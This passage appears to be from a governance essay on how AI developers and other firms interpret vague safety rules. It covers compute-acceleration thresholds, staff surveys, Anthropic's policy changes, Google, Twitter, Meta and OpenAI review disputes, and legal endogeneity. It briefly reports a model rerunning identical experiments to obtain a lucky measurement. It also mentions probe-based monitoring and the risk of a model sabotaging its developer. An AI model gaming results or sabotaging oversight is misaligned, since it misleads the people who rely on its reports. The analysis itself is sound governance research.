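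The safeguard needs its own definition of "harmful". To block harmful hacking by users of the public version of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic first screens all traffic with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. A separate model then examines whatever the probe flags and helps decide whether to block it. Staff trained these filters on examples of prohibited conversations, adding variations and giving extra weight to long automated tasks. In practice, "harmful" means whatever resembles those examples. The hard cases are activities with both defensive and offensive uses, such as writing code that exploits a flaw, which a company might do to test its own systems. When an engineer labels such an example as prohibited, the decision will affect thousands of users, and a lawyer may never review it.

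### What a doubled rate of progress means

Anthropic followed the same steps, with more mathematics, to set its research threshold. The policy describes the danger as AI that can fully automate or "dramatically accelerate" research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons or AI itself. Anthropic tests only AI research, which it finds easiest to assess and where it expects models to be strongest. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress reaches double its normal rate, which is how Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration.

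Because progress compounds, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a ninefold gain becomes an 81-fold one, and the table shows which combinations of growth would be enough.

| One year of progress | Computing power | Algorithmic efficiency | Total gain | Doubled rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 3× | 3× | 9× | No |
| Algorithms improve twice as fast | 3× | 9× | 27× | No |
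| Both grow twice as fast | 9× | 9× | 81× | Yes |
| Algorithms improve three times as fast | 3× | 27× | 81× | Yes |

The last row matters most if automated researchers improve algorithms but cannot build data centres any faster. They would then have to fit three years of algorithmic progress into one to double the overall rate of progress, which makes the threshold harder to reach than it sounds.

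Anthropic does not measure the 81-fold gain directly. It combines results from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks into one capability score, using a statistical method that estimates test difficulty and model ability on a common scale. It then plots its best models' scores over time, fits separate straight lines to the earlier and later parts, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would suggest that the rate of progress had doubled. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects to any such calculation because no scale of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. If that is right, whether the rate has doubled depends partly on the scale the researchers picked.

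For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where researchers divided the earlier period from the later one. The threshold is a doubling, so the low figure falls just short of it and the high figure is more than twice it. Anthropic published the whole range, so readers can see how much the choice of dividing point matters.

The choice of baseline also matters, because AI progress can nearly double in speed for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes recent acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

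Anthropic partly deals with this by requiring a doubling over the fastest extended progress it has seen "in the absence of significant AI contributions". Someone has to decide when AI contributions became significant. A researcher who thinks this happened only recently can include the faster years in the baseline. If Epoch AI's figure also held for Anthropic's models, a model would then need nearly four times the pre-2024 rate to cross the threshold. A researcher who thinks AI tools were already contributing significantly in 2024 would base the comparison on the slower, earlier years and find the threshold crossed much sooner.

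### Whether AI caused the doubling

Even if a doubling is clear, version 3.4 also requires it to be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation and not to more staff or computing power. "Plausible" is a low standard of proof, but "substantially attributable" means that automation must account for a large share of the doubling, so two careful readers could weigh the same evidence differently.

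Anthropic concluded in April that human research had caused the jump with Mythos Preview. The people involved told it in interviews that the AI models of the time had given them little help. These interviews were its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could share least, although it gave outside reviewers more detail. Anthropic added that the trend reflected help from earlier models, so even if AI had caused the jump, Mythos Preview would not be responsible. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replies that this seems backward, since a more capable model should speed up research even more than its predecessors did. Redwood Research has the stronger argument, because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

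Their larger disagreement is about what a staff survey implies. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this less than doubled overall progress, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain "roughly an order of magnitude larger", or about 40-fold. Redwood Research estimates that it would take a gain of about fivefold.

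Redwood Research's estimate comes from a simple model. If staff work *s* times as fast, algorithmic progress speeds up by *s* to the power 0.55, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Algorithms account for two thirds of overall progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs, which do not speed up. The overall rate is therefore:

(2/3 × *s*^0.55) + 1/3

A fourfold speed-up of staff gives 1.75 times the normal rate of progress, and doubling the rate takes a speed-up of about 5.3-fold. But Redwood Research is unsure of the exponent and considers 0.3 somewhat plausible, which would raise the required speed-up to about 21-fold. If algorithms also account for only half of progress, as in Anthropic's 3 × 3 example, it rises to about 39-fold, close to Anthropic's figure. Anthropic did not publish its own estimates in the system card, so it may have reached its figure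 another way. Changing two uncertain numbers in the model is enough to move a fourfold speed-up from near the threshold to far below it.

The survey answer is also uncertain, because Anthropic did not publish the question. "Four times as productive" might mean that staff do everything four times as fast, or that their current tasks would take four times as long without AI. The second claim is weaker if they took on some of those tasks only because AI made them easy. Redwood Research guesses that the true speed-up in the first sense is about 1.55 times. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated such gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now contribute eight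 times as many lines of code a day, but warns that this "almost certainly" overstates the true gain.

### When staff surveys and expert opinion decide

Anthropic relies on opinion partly because its tests have become too easy for its models. It used to reason that a model that failed certain research tasks could not speed up research much. By April 2026 its models beat the top human standard on nearly all of those tasks, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out a large speedup. It had already begun asking its staff by late 2025, when the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 listed an internal survey of model use among the autonomy evaluations.

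In February 2026, a survey of 16 employees became the main evidence for Claude Opus 4.6. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five employees initially answered something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

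In those conversations, the surveyors were interpreting the threshold by telling colleagues what it meant. But they contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk, so an employee who answered "unlikely" because they had too strict a threshold in mind would not have had the same chance to reconsider.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found other problems with the survey. The lowest answer was a chance of less than 50 percent, so employees who put the risk at 40 percent and at zero would have given the same answer. The survey also introduced its central question as being about abilities "we don't expect to see". One of the five employees never directly answered the question, even in the follow-up. METR also argued that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers, for example by running every experiment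 while humans chose the direction. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that view on its own tests and on months of public use, and judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though it asked for no redactions.

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. This time Anthropic did not follow up, although it suspected that the numbers would fall if it did. The main evidence was now a "qualitative judgment" by the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The RSO had talked to employees and observed their work. To explain this judgment, Anthropic published examples of the model's mistakes. In one, the model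 finished improving some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a lucky measurement.

The RSO thus both interpreted the policy and weighed the evidence under it. Anthropic conceded that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for the judgement. For Mythos 5.1 it again relied mainly on what staff had seen in daily use, but it added a score threshold on a test called CoBench. The test gives a model a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages and asks it to find the cause of a real fault that engineers have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. Outsiders can hold Anthropic to that figure if a later model reaches it, but not to its internal measures of how much AI speeds up research, many of which it redacts from its public risk report.

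Experts also judged whether Mythos 5.1 could help create new biological or chemical weapons. The policy's threshold is whether the model can substitute for "one of a small number" of world-leading specialists. Anthropic turned this into a scale from 0 to 4, with 4 for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Two chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The biologists' median score was 2. Nobody gave it a 4, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold.

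In another, less reassuring exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and the best generalist team outscored a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely closed the gap with the specialists in this case. It gave more weight to the model's lack of new ideas and poor strategic judgement, but still applied stronger safeguards than it had used for weaker models.

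OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes a similar process. OpenAI sets performance levels on proxy tests in advance, and a model that reaches them may have crossed a threshold. Staff then consider other evidence, such as expert testing, and make a "holistic judgment" to decide whether it has. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI combined proxy tests with expert opinion when it concluded that nobody had demonstrated long-range autonomy.

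Both companies rely on judgement in the end, but critics can use Anthropic's doubled rate in calculations. Redwood Research could not have argued that a fourfold speed-up comes close to the threshold if Anthropic hadn't published one. OpenAI's second tier for loss of control describes a model "broadly equivalent" to a human expert on complex tasks, which is much harder to dispute with arithmetic. OpenAI is more exact about novices and weapons, where it asks how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that date is fixed, a company cannot argue that each new model adds little to the one before.

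### What happens when developers get vague instructions

Experiments on how engineers handle vague requirements come from outside the frontier companies. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2026) asked 194 participants in a graduate course to write explanations for an imaginary AI device that screens for diabetic eye disease. The assignment was about eight hours of work. In the first of two experiments, some participants received a one-sentence policy that called for "clear, timely, and accessible" explanations, and others received the same sentence with a detailed list of requirements. The researchers also varied whether the policy gave its purpose as effective teamwork with AI, gave it as human dignity, or stated no purpose.

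None of this made much difference. Participants often ignored the policy and wrote explanations that nurses and patients would struggle to understand. When the researchers enforced the policy more strictly in the second experiment, formal compliance improved, but most explanations still did not suit their readers.

The participants had only a few hours of training in explaining AI systems, while the people who test frontier models are often specialists, so the specialists' work may not be as poor. The effect of enforcement is more likely to be similar at AI companies. A state can check whether a company published a required summary more easily than whether it chose a good proxy, and a company could improve its formal compliance with SB 53 while its tests stayed just as weak.

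*Engaged AI Governance* shows how much interpretation can happen before engineers see a requirement. The startup in the study had about ten people in development and related roles. Its AI governance officer, who was also one of the two researchers, condensed the relevant parts of the EU AI Act into 14 requirements, leaving out duties that mainly concerned company leaders or outside checks. He then adapted the requirements in two meetings with the chief technology officer. The development team discussed them only afterwards, in a workshop.

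The developers thought some requirements matched what they already wanted to do, some were already met by their current work, and the rest were administrative overhead. The second reaction is the hardest to assess from outside, because "we already do this" may be accurate or may be the reading that requires no work. The study covered one small company whose products did not fall into the Act's high-risk categories, so it can't show how often each of these happens at a frontier developer, where far more people handle a requirement before it becomes a test.

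Some developers may instead ask a language model what the law requires. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) presents a tool that compares a description of an AI system with five enacted or proposed laws, including the EU AI Act, in under two minutes and for about $3. Its ratings correlated moderately well with those of experts, at 0.63 for how far a system violated a provision and 0.76 for whether the provision was relevant, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The twelve practitioners who tried it took an average of 28 minutes to describe their systems.

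Yang and colleagues designed the tool for small teams without legal staff, and SB 53 is not among the five, so the tool's accuracy has little bearing on frontier law. Its dependence on the developer's own description is more relevant to frontier companies. If a developer leaves out a feature that triggers a duty, the tool will probably miss the duty, and a company lawyer who works from a safety team's summary can miss one in the same way.

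## How launch decisions settle what a requirement means

Staff can disagree for months about what a requirement means or which test fits it, but a launch date forces somebody to act on one reading. A product team will probably pick a reading it can satisfy in the time left. If nobody has objected to its plan, the team may assume the plan complies and not notice that it has chosen a reading.

Later teams can then treat the release as a precedent, though not a binding one. The paperwork from the earlier launch is the easiest to reuse, and a manager who hears that a safeguard is necessary can ask why the last product went out without it. Company lawyers also have a reason to defend the old reading, because adopting a stricter one would imply that the earlier release broke the rule. A reading that one team chose in a hurry can therefore become company practice without a lawyer, an executive or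 the board deciding that it should.

It is unknown how often launch decisions at AI companies settle what a safety requirement means. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex, which it largely repeated for its next model, fits this pattern but is only one example.

### A simple model of the first release

A small model illustrates why the first release might matter so much. Its numbers do not come from data about any company.

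Suppose *n* teams each interpret the same requirement. Strictness runs from 0, which demands almost nothing, to 1, the most demanding reading anyone could defend. Each team's reading is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale, independently of the others. The team with the least strict reading has the least work to do, so it ships first, and every other team adopts its reading.

The precedent is then the lowest of *n* random numbers. The chance that one team's reading is stricter than some level *x* is 1 − *x*, so the chance that all of them are stricter is (1 − *x*)^*n*. Integrating that chance from 0 to 1 gives the expected value of the lowest reading:

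∫₀¹ (1 − *x*)^*n* d*x* = 1/(*n* + 1)

With five teams, the expected precedent is about 0.17, although the average reading is 0.5. The precedent has a 97 percent chance of being less strict than 0.5. With ten teams, the expected precedent falls to 0.09. Nobody in the model acts in bad faith, and the teams as a group are no more lenient than they would be in a company where the strictest team ships first.

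The assumptions are strong, and the result changes a lot without them.

| Change to the model | Expected precedent with five teams |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17 |
| The least strict team ships first half the time, and otherwise any team is equally likely to | 0.33 |
| A central reviewer raises any reading below 0.4 to 0.4 | 0.41 |
| Clearer text keeps all readings between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.43 |

In practice, the central reviewer's minimum becomes the company's standard, so a lenient reviewer doesn't help much. If the minimum is *m* and there are *n* teams, the expected precedent is *m* + (1 − *m*)^(*n*+1)/(*n* + 1). With five teams, a minimum of 0.4 gives 0.41, because at least one team will usually fall below 0.4 and have to come up to it. A minimum of 0.1 gives 0.19, which is hardly better than having no reviewer.

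Other assumptions can fail too. If every team asks the same lawyer, their readings will be alike and the number of teams won't matter. A careful team may ship first because it started earlier, and a public scandal can discredit a precedent. The model probably fits a company with hundreds of product teams better than a frontier developer that releases a few large AI models a year and sends each to the same executives.

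Most large companies have some kind of reviewer, so a team in a hurry to release a product has to deal with one. In five cases at Google, Anthropic, Twitter, Meta and OpenAI, the release went ahead, or nearly did, because someone decided the rule did not cover it, changed the rule, let the team approve its own work or reported an approval that had not been given.

### Scope defined away: Gemini 2.5 Pro

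Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and labelled it "experimental". Within a week it made the model available to free users of its Gemini app. It did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until 16 April, 22 days after the release. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* lists the delay among several signs of corner-cutting in the industry and describes Google's first report as light on details.

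In July 2023, Google and other companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new public releases of models more powerful than the existing frontier. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google also agreed to be open about how it carries out its safety commitments, but neither promise came with a deadline.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April 2025 that Google had not published a model card because it considered the release experimental. Doshi said Google wanted to release the model in a limited way, gather feedback and improve it, and would publish a card when the model became generally available. Doshi added that Google had already tested the model for safety.

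This argument has some merit, because a report on a model that is about to change may be out of date within weeks, and a developer does learn from early users. But the White House commitment covers "public releases", and a model that anyone can open in a free app is public in the ordinary sense. The label also can't explain why another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had no card when TechCrunch found that Google had made it generally available. Google's better defence is that it had no deadline and published a card before general availability in June. Its later documentation reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning level for hacking, though not the threshold itself. That result would have been more useful to outsiders at the time of the release.

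In August 2025 about 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks.

SB 53 has since removed the timing defence for the developers it covers, who must publish their transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. The scope argument could return, though, because the statute's definition of "deploy" excludes making a model available to others primarily to develop or evaluate it. A company could therefore claim that a public "experimental" release is an evaluation. That claim would be weak if people use the model for everyday work. But a product manager may choose the label for marketing reasons long before a lawyer considers what it implies, and by then the company may prefer to defend the label.

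### Text changed before launch: Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, eight days after loosening one of the security requirements for the model. Opus 4 was its first model released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger safeguards in Anthropic's scaling policy at the time. The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal a model's weights.

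Anthropic changed its policy on theft by insiders. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March, promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded any insider who was sophisticated or working for a state.

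"Sophisticated" here describes a person's access, not their skill. Employees count as sophisticated if they have continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, even if they know nothing about hacking. The basic category contains only people without such access. The new wording therefore excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights, which could be a large group at a company where many researchers run models every day. The main text of version 2.2 still lists "internal employees" among the attackers the standard covers, so a reader has to find the footnote to learn how few of the threats from employees are still included.

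Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog. One reason for ASL-3 is the danger that a model helps novices make weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger depends on many people getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards for anyone who uses it) than through theft. It added that only a relatively small number of employees might be able to steal a model. The other reason for ASL-3 is automated AI research, where Anthropic worried that a model could sabotage the company from inside, which does not require theft.

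The argument about sabotage is sound. The one about weapons has a gap, because the number of possible thieves doesn't limit how many people might end up with the model. One employee could publish the weights, and anyone with enough computing power could then run the model without safeguards. Anthropic may be right that a jailbreak is the more likely route, but that is a reason to spend more on preventing jailbreaks and doesn't determine how much protection against employees is enough.

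Just after the launch, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research publicly objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered its security standard at the last minute. The timing matters because Anthropic's policy required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Obsolete reports that Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and applied the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic then had to meet the security standard, use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, or hold the model back. Whether it could have met the older wording is not publicly known, so the change may have made the launch possible or made no difference to it.

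Less than two months before the launch, Anthropic had also dropped its 2023 promise to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. The changelog for version 2.1 records the decision not to keep a commitment of this kind, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. A spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could update the policy at any time, pointing out that amendments require the board's approval.

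That reply was about ASL-4, but the same procedure applied to the change on insiders. The procedure lets the board object and makes the new text public before it takes effect, which is more than OpenAI did when it announced its reading of the misalignment clause in a system card. However, the same two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), propose changes to the policy and decide whether a model has met it. If they conclude that a safeguard is unnecessary and also want to launch a model that lacks it, the board needs a way to tell whether the conclusion or the wish to launch came first.

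Under Version 2.2, Anthropic would also follow the judgement of the RSO or the chief executive where the policy was "unintentionally ambiguous", and aim to clarify the wording in the next update. A reading adopted for one launch could then become the written rule for later ones. The policy did not specify who decides whether an ambiguity was intentional.

### Self-certification: Twitter and Meta

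FTC orders required both Twitter and Meta to consider privacy before launching products. Such an order follows an investigation of one company and can last 20 years. Twitter had been under one since 2011. In May 2022 it paid $150 million to settle allegations that it had targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided for account security. Its revised order required it to examine and address the privacy and security risks of new products.

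Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and wanted to relaunch its subscription service, Twitter Blue, within days. The Verge reported that he had threatened to fire the staff working on it if they missed the deadline. On 10 November it published a message a company lawyer had posted for colleagues. The lawyer wrote that the legal department would now ask engineers to "self-certify" that their work complied with FTC requirements and other laws, and that this would put the engineers at personal and legal risk. Twitter's heads of security, privacy and compliance had just resigned.

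The message is one unhappy employee's description of a plan, so it does not prove that any engineer signed a certificate. Firmer evidence about the launch comes from a September 2023 court filing, in which the US government cited sworn testimony by former employees that the relaunch of Twitter Blue had not gone through the company's normal security and privacy review. However, the government chose which parts of the testimony to quote and was in a dispute with the company.

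Musk told staff by email that Twitter would do whatever it took to follow both the letter and the spirit of the FTC's order. His lawyer, Alex Spiro, told them that the obligation was the company's and that employees would not go to jail over it. The company, by then called X, later accused the FTC of bias and asked a court to end or loosen the order, but the court refused.

If engineers did certify their own work, each would have had to decide what the order required, whether the product met it, and whether to admit it if it didn't, all under a deadline and with their job at stake. Few engineers would have read the order. Many engineers in Waldman's study settled privacy questions by intuition, even at companies that had privacy teams. Spiro's reassurance may have been legally correct, but it also removed one reason for an engineer to refuse to sign.

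In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier FTC order. The new order required it to carry out a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it, and to document its decisions. Human reviewers had to approve most significant changes. In May 2025 Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond reported for NPR that internal documents showed Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, which would list the risks and the requirements to meet before launch. The team itself would then verify that it had met those requirements.

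Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the system's decisions. This could be consistent with the documents if about 90% of Meta's reviews are low-risk. But NPR also reported that Meta was considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Much then depends on who decides which projects are low-risk, and whether projects in those areas can ever qualify.

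Automated review has an advantage over Twitter's reported plan because every team gets its requirements from the same system, so the most lenient team can't adopt its own reading. The people who write the questionnaire and the system's rules now interpret the requirements, like the central reviewer in the model above. The system's weakness, like PASTA's, is that it depends on the team's own description of its product. Zvika Krieger, a former Meta director of responsible innovation, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly evaluate them on privacy. In Krieger's experience, some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking that missed significant risks.

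The FTC's summary of the 2019 order does not specify that a person must carry out the review. Meta complies if a questionnaire and an instant answer count as a review, but much of the new process may not qualify if a review has to involve someone who could notice a problem that the product team missed. Meta seems to have adopted the first reading by building the system. In October 2025 it cut jobs in the group that reviewed products for risk, which will make it harder to go back to human review.

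### An approval misreported: the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before release. Former insiders have described several occasions when a version of GPT-4 went without the board's review, or almost did.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing containing the unreleased GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it found out. Microsoft first denied that the test had used OpenAI's models and later acknowledged that it had. If Kokotajlo is right about the board's response, the first release settled in practice what the review requirement meant, because the board accepted a launch that it should have reviewed beforehand.

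Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had assured the company's directors in late 2022 that the safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

Mira Murati described a similar episode from her time as OpenAI's chief technology officer in a video deposition that formed part of the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Asked whether that was true, she said "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's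 "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the board.

Murati is a good witness to what Altman told her, but she relied on Kwon for what the lawyers had decided. Her testimony leaves some room for a misunderstanding. For instance, Altman may have taken a remark by Kwon about one part of the review to cover all of it. Murati now runs a rival AI company, which could bias her account, although she also criticised the directors for firing Altman in 2023. No written legal conclusion about the model is public, so it is unclear what the legal department decided, or whether anyone had asked it to decide.

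News reports of the testimony differ on what Altman claimed, and the difference would matter inside a company. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, describes him as claiming that the lawyers had cleared the model to bypass the board, which would be an exemption for one model. Peters reports the claim as being that the model didn't need the review at all. That is an interpretation of the rule's scope, so the next team with a similar model could have relied on it. A lawyer's advice can change in the same way as colleagues pass it on.

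Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati. He contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later and cheaper version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Hagey's account also identifies GPT-4 Turbo as the model that Altman and Murati discussed. If that is correct, Molo's contention conflicts with Murati's testimony that the model did go through the board. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Molo described his version of events to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, who said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer's answer assumed that Molo's facts were right, and Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour.

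Altman told the jury that he disagreed with testimony portraying him as dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had earlier commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to review his dismissal, and announced in 2024 that the review had traced it to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's shift away from its original structure, so the verdict doesn't establish who was right about the safety board.

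Claims about what the lawyers think are unusually easy to get wrong and hard to check. Legal advice is confidential, most employees would not think to ask the general counsel to confirm what the chief executive told them, and the reported advice usually suits a team that wants to launch. Murati was senior enough to ask. Bensinger and Babu (2026) quote her broader complaint that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". An executive who does that can leave two teams with different readings of the same rule, each believing that the company has authorized its reading.

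Directors have the same difficulty. Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, The Mendocino Voice reports. OpenAI's nonprofit board was meant to resist commercial pressure, but it depended on executives to tell it what they had released and who had approved it. Toner learned that approvals were missing only because she asked for documents.

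### Why companies let product teams decide

Despite these cases, there are good reasons to let product teams decide many questions about what a requirement means, and the most obvious is speed. A large software company changes its products constantly, and most changes carry little risk. If specialists have to approve all of them, urgent repairs wait in the same queue as new features, and the specialists have less time for the dangerous changes. Under Meta's plan, if automation handled 90 percent of reviews and the number of reviewers stayed the same, each remaining project could in principle get ten times as much attention. Meta's later job cuts suggest that it used at least part of the gain to save money.

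Product teams also know things that reviewers don't, such as which data a feature collects, what users do with it and what will break if they switch it off. A reviewer who works from a two-page summary may demand a safeguard that does nothing, or miss a danger that the team could have pointed out. It was Murati, a technical executive, who noticed and corrected the discrepancy about the safety board. Review by several departments doesn't guarantee a good result either, even when they all approve, as happened with Meta's chatbot standards, which legal, policy and engineering staff had all approved.

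Anthropic has had rules that were too rigid for the people doing the work. In the changelog, it explained that it had lengthened its three-month testing interval because the schedule forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. It also stopped specifying tests in advance because its most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each of them. This is the company's own account of why it loosened its rules, but the problem is believable, since a test that directors approved in January may be useless by June if models can easily pass it by then.

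The argument is strongest where changes are small, frequent and reversible. If a team misjudges a new button, users complain and the team removes it. Such feedback is much less useful for catastrophic risks. A model that could help someone make a weapon might serve millions of people for months without any sign of trouble, and its developers could take that as proof that they had interpreted the requirement correctly. Product knowledge also helps more with establishing the facts of a launch than with deciding what a requirement means. The Gemini team knew better than anyone how Google was releasing its model, but that did not make it the best judge of whether the release was "public".

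A product team's reading of a requirement is also more likely to go unchallenged when the groups that could dispute it disappear, even if nobody has given the product team new authority. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness Team, testified in the Musk trial that the company had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products while she was there, and that it dissolved her team in 2024. The Mendocino Voice reports that OpenAI offered the team's members a chance to find other jobs in the company, but that Campbell saw none that would let her do the same work.

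A company can also let teams handle small changes but decide for itself what counts as small. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo one. Anthropic defined this as at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements from other techniques. Below that level, a model needed no further testing unless the RSO ordered it. Anthropic conceded that measuring effective compute was an open research question and that it counted months only because it had nothing more precise. Even so, a team that wanted to avoid the assessment would have had to dispute a measurement or a date, whereas Google's product staff could put Gemini 2.5 Pro outside the company's reporting promise by calling it experimental.

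## How regulators and courts accept or reject a company's reading

Regulators and courts usually see a company's reading of a requirement long after the company settled on it by launching a product. By then other companies may have adopted similar readings, and officials may have little else to compare it with. Sociologists who studied American employment law found that judges increasingly accepted employers' procedures as evidence that the employers had obeyed the law. They call this legal endogeneity, because the law's meaning comes partly from the organisations it regulates.

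### How employers' procedures became proof of compliance

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not clearly define it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career studying how employers defined it themselves, and she set out her full theory in *Working Law* (2016).

Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), a podcast episode about Edelman's work, lists three features that leave employers to work out what a law means: ambiguous wording, rules about procedures, and weak enforcement. SB 53 arguably has all three. Its key terms are vague, most of its duties are to write, publish and report, and its fines are small for the large AI companies it covers.

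Employers then create offices and procedures that look like compliance. Edelman's *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, from 1990, followed personnel practices in 52 organisations and found that civil rights laws encouraged employers to adopt formal procedures by making arbitrary management look illegitimate. Her larger 1992 study used a nationwide survey of 346 organisations to model when they created equal opportunity offices and anti-discrimination rules. Both spread in the decades after the Act, and employers with close ties to government tended to adopt them sooner. Edelman argued that employers wanted visible symbols of compliance that would satisfy outsiders while leaving managers free to run the business. The survey is better evidence of how these symbols spread than of whether discrimination fell. Dobbin and Sutton, in *The Strength of a Weak State*, found a similar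 pattern in 279 organisations, which set up personnel, safety, benefits and anti-discrimination departments when federal employment law expanded.

In the third stage, professionals come to agree that these structures protect an employer. Edelman and two colleagues studied this in 1999 by looking at grievance procedures, which let employees complain inside the company. Personnel specialists recommended the procedures as a defence against lawsuits, whether or not they reduced discrimination. Employment lawyers told clients the same thing and later argued it before judges.

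Finally, judges accept the argument. No federal discrimination statute required employers to have a grievance procedure, but many adopted one on professionals' advice. Enough of them did so that the advice became partly true in 1998, when the Supreme Court made such procedures relevant to an employer's defence in some harassment cases.

### What judges did with those procedures

To measure the last stage, *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. A judge counted as deferring to a structure if they treated it as a sign of non-discrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it was inadequate. Deference increased over the period. It was most likely when the employee had little power and when the judge had to rule on something nobody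 could observe directly, such as an employer's intent.

In a 2000 case, an employee of the crystal maker Baccarat said her supervisor had harassed her. Under the company's policy, she was supposed to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and the policy included no promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but ruled for the company, writing that "any reasonable policy will do". In a 1986 case, by contrast, a court examined a power company's rule against employing relatives. It found that the company had often not applied the rule to men whose wives worked there, and ruled for the woman whose promotion the company had refused.

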